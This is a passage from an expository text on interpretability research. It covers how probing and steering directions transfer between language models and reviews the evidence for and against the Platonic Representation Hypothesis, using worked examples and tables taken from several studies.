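The earlier example in which sunlight affected both coordinates shows the difference. Stripes shifted activations along (1, 0), but the direction (1, −1) separated zebras from horses. Suppose that *B* doubles the first coordinate:

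| Photograph | Activation in *A* | Activation in *B* | Score in *B* along (0.5, −1) | Score in *B* along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in sun | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | 1 | 10 |
| Zebra in shade | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| Horse in sun | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Horse in shade | (−3, −2) | (−6, −2) | −1 | −10 |

The rule for probes halves the first weight, which gives (0.5, −1) and the same scores as in *A*. The rule for steering doubles that weight, and the resulting probe misclassifies two of the four photographs. Doubling is correct for steering vectors, however, because changing a horse's activation into a zebra's requires adding (2, 0) in *A* and (4, 0) in *B*.

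### Transfer between language models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested both rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and translated directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between every pair of models. They used a covariance-corrected difference of means for probing and the uncorrected difference for steering.

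They compared each transferred direction with the receiving model's own. For probes, they measured how much of the AUROC above chance (0.5) the transferred probe kept, relative to the receiving model's own probe. If the model's own probe scores 0.96 and the transferred one 0.89, the share is 0.39/0.46, or 85 per cent. For steering, they measured how much each vector changed the model's preference for true answers or positive words, after scaling the vectors to change its predictions on unrelated text by the same average amount.

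| From → to | Truth: probe (%) | Truth: steering (%) | Sentiment: probe (%) | Sentiment: steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. Using the wrong rule could make the transfer fail. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10 and 17 per cent of their performance (a negative value means the ranking was reversed). Steering vectors carried out of Gemma by the probe rule had between −13 and 7 per cent of their normal effect. When the researchers restricted the map to a rotation, the probes worked about as well as before in 10 of the 12 cases. The researchers did not test steering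 with this restriction.

The gap between probes and steering vectors is less certain than it appears in the table. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can lose much of its separation between classes and still keep most of its score. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that separation directly, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of it and did better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases, instead of 11. The maps also predicted activations less well on texts about the concepts than on neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are not independent.

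A low cosine similarity between a transferred steering vector and the receiving model's own vector does not mean that the transfer failed. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, yet they achieved about 70 per cent of its effect. Gemma's vector separated positive from negative reviews poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, so much of its length probably lay along directions unrelated to sentiment.

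*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to a 9-billion-parameter one. These vectors change the language of a response. For some languages they worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors, but for others they hardly worked. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps steering vectors from small models to large ones, but its formula adds the map's constant, which the derivation above removes. Adding the constant pushes every transferred vector in the same direction, whatever its concept.

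One can also fit the map from the two models' stored output vectors for the same tokens, without running any text through either model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used this method to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals.

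This success is somewhat surprising. The model takes the dot product of an output vector with an activation, as a probe does, so a map fitted on output vectors should follow the rule for probes and carry steering vectors correctly only if it is close to a rotation. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same method for a probe vector, to which the argument applies directly. It fitted the map on 100,000 tokens and carried the vector from a model trained for one task to a general reasoning model.

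*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between models on the vectors for one set of concepts, then tests whether it also maps the vectors for other concepts, including from language models to image models. The controls include random directions and a rotation fitted on mismatched concepts. If the models really correspond, the correctly fitted rotation should outperform these controls.

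### Translation without paired inputs

All these methods need the two models to share something, such as texts, anchors or tokens. Without it, we have two clouds of points and do not know which points correspond. If the clouds have the same irregular shape, we may still be able to find the rotation that aligns them.

This is impossible when the shape is symmetrical. The centered activations of the four photographs in the first section, (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), are the corners of a rectangle. A copy of the rectangle fits onto the original in four ways, two of which swap zebras with horses, and we can't tell from the unpaired activations which of the four is right.

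In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated *text embeddings* between models without paired examples. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for example in a search system. Their method learns to translate embeddings from different models into and out of a shared space. Another network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators are trained to make this difficult. Translating an embedding to the other model and back must also return nearly the original vector, and similar texts must keep similar embeddings.

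The translated embeddings had high cosine similarity to the receiving model's own embeddings of the same texts, even when the two models had different designs and training data. This creates a security risk because someone who obtained only the vectors from a database could translate them for a model they can use and infer sensitive information about the documents.

However, a translation can meet all the training conditions and still be wrong. One that swapped zebras with horses would produce realistic vectors, recover the original vectors after a round trip and preserve every similarity, so checking the result still requires some known pairs. If the two collections contain different kinds of text, their clouds of vectors may also differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The method translates only one final vector per text, so its success does not show that one could transfer probes or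 steering vectors between the inner layers of language models without paired inputs.

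## Whether different models converge on the same representation

Some pairs of networks have representations similar enough for a simple map to translate between them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks' representations converge as the networks become larger and more capable, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from different kinds of input, such as images and text.

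The claim is about the pattern of similarity between inputs, the same table of dot products that CKA compares, and not about the coordinates of activations, which are arbitrary. Huh and colleagues also propose an endpoint for the convergence, "a shared statistical model of reality". The name "Platonic representation hypothesis" refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the events that produce them are like the world outside the cave.

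According to Quanta Magazine (2026), work on Huh and colleagues' paper began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks trained on more data performed better at many tasks but did not know why. It was published as a position paper, which argues for a view as well as reporting experiments.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause of convergence is training on many tasks, since fewer representations work well for a hundred tasks than for ten. Another is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to come close to it. The last is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to find simple ones, partly because of explicit penalties on large weights.

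A small experiment in *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests that models need some such bias, as well as data and capacity, to converge. The experiment used pairs of linear autoencoders trained from different random weights. Many solutions reconstruct the input equally well, and ordinary gradient descent reached one that depended on the starting weights. None of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With a penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Real networks are far more complicated, and the same study's image classifiers agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

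### A world in which convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealized world. Each event in it produces exactly one image and one text, and each image or text comes from exactly one event. A *contrastive* learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together from random pairs. Under some further conditions, its best possible representation *f* satisfies

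*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations. If zebras make up 1 per cent of observations and grassland 2 per cent, and 0.5 per cent of nearby pairs combine them, the two occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is 3.2.

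Because each image corresponds to exactly one text, images of zebras and grassland occur together as often as the texts about them. A learner that sees only images and one that reads only text therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, up to a constant. In a real example, Huh and colleagues computed which colours are alike from how often they occur together in photographs, and the result roughly matched both the arrangement of colours in language models and human perception.

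Real images and texts do not correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the less information two kinds of input share, the less similar their representations can become.

### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Their experiments used the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each input *i*, one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*), and calculates the share that both lists contain:

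*s* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

To compare a vision model with a language model, one uses photographs with captions and gives each model its own half of the pair. Suppose that these are the three nearest neighbours of a zebra on a plain:

| Rank | Vision model, from the photographs | Language model, from the captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zebra in a zoo | Zebra in a zoo |
| 2 | Horse on a plain | Map of a safari park |
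| 3 | Elephants at a waterhole | Horse on a plain |

Two of the three neighbours appear in both lists, so this input scores 2/3. The neighbours' order and distances don't affect the score.

If the two models were unrelated, each neighbour in the first list would appear in the second with probability *k*/(*n* − 1), however wide the layers are. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this chance level is just under 0.01.

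### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by average performance on a set of visual tasks. Representations from models in the most capable groups were more alike in which photographs they placed close together than those from weaker models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The score was the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbours that two models had in common, taking the highest value over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. Scores were higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, but fell after it was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet images. Longer, more detailed captions also raised the scores, as one would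 expect if missing information limits agreement.

The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Calibrating scores against shuffled pairs

Larger models can also score higher without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. First, wider layers raise the CKA of unrelated activations through the small-sample bias described earlier, and some layers in this comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the highest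 score across all pairs tends to be higher for the deeper models by chance alone.

Their remedy, *null calibration*, extends the shuffling test described earlier by recalculating the maximum over layers after each shuffle of the captions. The threshold *c* is the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

*s*′ = max[(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), 0].

Calibration can reverse a ranking. For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.36.

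Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 items. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for the Procrustes measure. Calibration reduced these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends on the distances between nearby inputs showed no similarity after calibration.

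Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis. It is a weaker claim, because two models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour.

### Searching among millions of items

The surviving score can also be high because a small collection offers few alternatives. Among 1,024 assorted images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models may agree on it. Among a million images, the nearest photograph may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The table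 gives scores for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Items searched | Score with *k* = 10 | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a larger collection does not always make scores collapse. When *k* was set to one-hundredth of the collection's size, the vision-language scores also stayed stable as the collection grew. Among a million items, better language models were more similar to vision models with *k* = 10,000 but not with *k* = 10. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

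With *k* = 10 and 15 million items, the remaining agreement of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so above-chance agreement is not evidence that models converge to the same representation.

They also extended the comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models stayed the same, so the result does not rule out further convergence when both kinds of model improve.

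To relax the one-to-one pairing, the researchers used a dataset with about a dozen generated images for each text, or a dozen captions for each image. Scores fell as they added alternatives, even when any image or caption belonging to the right item counted as a match. They attribute the drop to how the score is calculated rather than to the models. When each text has several images, an image's nearest neighbours are other images for the same text, but each text appears only once, so its nearest neighbours must be different texts.

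Missing detail in captions does not explain the whole gap. On ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words, similarity between vision and language representations stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here compared the full ranking of distances. Within single classes, such as one breed of dog, the RSA figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so on this measure the gap was not largest for the finest details.

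### Shared relations without shared distances

The neighbour score and CKA, which Gröger and colleagues contrast, differ in two ways at once. The neighbour score is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on how strongly each pair is related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a global measure that uses distances only to select which inputs are related. For each model, the method constructs the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. It then calculates the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

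Calibrated tree overlap was significant for all of the same 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

To find out whether distances converge too, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight,

*w* = exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / τ),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are its normalized lengths in the two models. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 with τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

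| Tolerance τ | Neighbours (%) | Spanning trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Any mismatch in length makes the scores fall as τ shrinks, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The upward trend with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared when You and colleagues compared video models with language models.

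### How the choice of criterion produces the conflict

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions about largely the same models because they test criteria of different strength. Exact agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on each input's nearest neighbours. Agreement on the order also implies agreement on the spanning tree, but agreement on neighbours does not imply agreement on the tree, or vice versa. The original hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, but its main evidence comes from neighbours, one of the weakest.

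Adding items while keeping *k* fixed brings the *k*th neighbour closer, so a nearest-neighbour score tests finer distinctions. In the study's measurements, a tenfold increase in the number of images left about 27 per cent of the overlap between vision and language models, 62 per cent between vision models, and 98 per cent between language models that differed only in random seed. The study therefore attributes at least part of the collapse in overlap among millions of items to this finer level of detail. Koepke and colleagues describe the same mechanism, so the dispute is mainly about how much detail two models must share before we call their representations the same.

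The global result reported by You et al. looks weaker in this analysis. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score with *k* = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the study could not establish that this number grows with model size.

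The loss of the CKA trend may come from the way Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. For shuffled inputs, the average CKA of two layers is

√(*R*_A*R*_B) / (*n* − 1),

where *R* is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. This chance level varies between layers, and the threshold for a maximum over layers stays close to the highest one, even if the best match occurs elsewhere. Suppose that a small model's best score is 0.50 and its highest chance level is 0.30, while a larger model's figures are 0.55 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are then about 0.29 and 0.18, so the trend reverses although the best match improved.

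The table gives the average rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA score over layers.

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer instead, the trend had the same sign as before in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for it is limited because the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families each included only three model sizes.

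Preprocessing can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is only one family at one depth, but it shows that even the neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, can depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

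CKA can be low even when two models rank all distances between inputs in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that this can happen with two contrastive learners that have different objectives. But for real vision and language models, allowing any increasing function between the two sets of distances, rather than only a straight line, explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch. These models therefore also differ in which inputs they place closer together.

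### Shared attributes as an explanation

A model could share neighbours with another without sharing distances if both recorded the same attributes but gave them different weights. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, develop this idea from the linear representation hypothesis. They write the activation for an input as

*f* = Σ *zᵢmᵢaᵢ* + η.

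Here *zᵢ* is 1 if the input has attribute *i* and 0 otherwise, *mᵢ* is the strength the model gives that attribute, *aᵢ* is the attribute's direction, and η is noise. Only the list of attributes, *z*, is common to all models.

Suppose a model represents a zebra as "animal, outdoors, striped", a horse as "animal, outdoors, brown" and a shirt as "clothing, indoors, striped", and the directions for these attributes are all perpendicular to each other. If every attribute has the same strength and each vector has length 1, the zebra's dot product is 0.67 with the horse and 0.33 with the shirt. If a second model puts 45 per cent of each vector's squared length on colour or pattern and splits the rest equally between the other two attributes, the dot products are 0.55 and 0.45. The horse is still the zebra's nearest neighbour, but the similarities have changed considerably.

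Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from many models and found that the latents were often more alike across vision and language models than the original activations were. Centering and rescaling the activations also consistently increased similarity. When they compared language models with text-embedding models, common words had neighbours that were more similar across the two than rare words did. The shortfall for rare words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of their frequency, as one would expect if it came from noise caused by limited data.

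The account explains several findings, but the sparse autoencoders are not an independent test of it because they are built on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions. They also did not increase similarity in every case. The word frequency result concerns only models of text, so it does not show why language models resemble vision models.

### From shared structure to reality

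*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on shared statistics of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, that they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself. Nearly all the experiments above bear on the modest reading.

The best argument for the strong reading starts with models that have little in common. DINOv2 was trained only on images and OpenLLaMA only on text, yet they share far more neighbours than chance predicts. This agreement disappears when the captions are shuffled, so it depends on matching each caption with the photograph it describes. The things that the photographs and captions both describe are an obvious common cause. A representation that captures how the world works would also be useful for many tasks, so training could favour it. Li and colleagues report supporting evidence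 from networks that predict how a simulated environment changes, although the networks' designs limited the agreement between them.

The opposing explanation is that models agree because they learn from people's choices about what to photograph, what to write about and which caption belongs with which image. Two models that learned only these habits would also put animals near animals and vehicles near vehicles. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human thinking, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for deciding what a representation is about.

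*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This objection is more about wording than mathematics, because in the idealized proof the tables of dot products do converge to a specific table of statistics about events. The proof's one-to-one assumption is a more serious weakness. Without it, a vision model and a language model could both be accurate and still differ, because photographs and sentences record different facts. Two models trained on the same misleading data could also agree perfectly and both be wrong.
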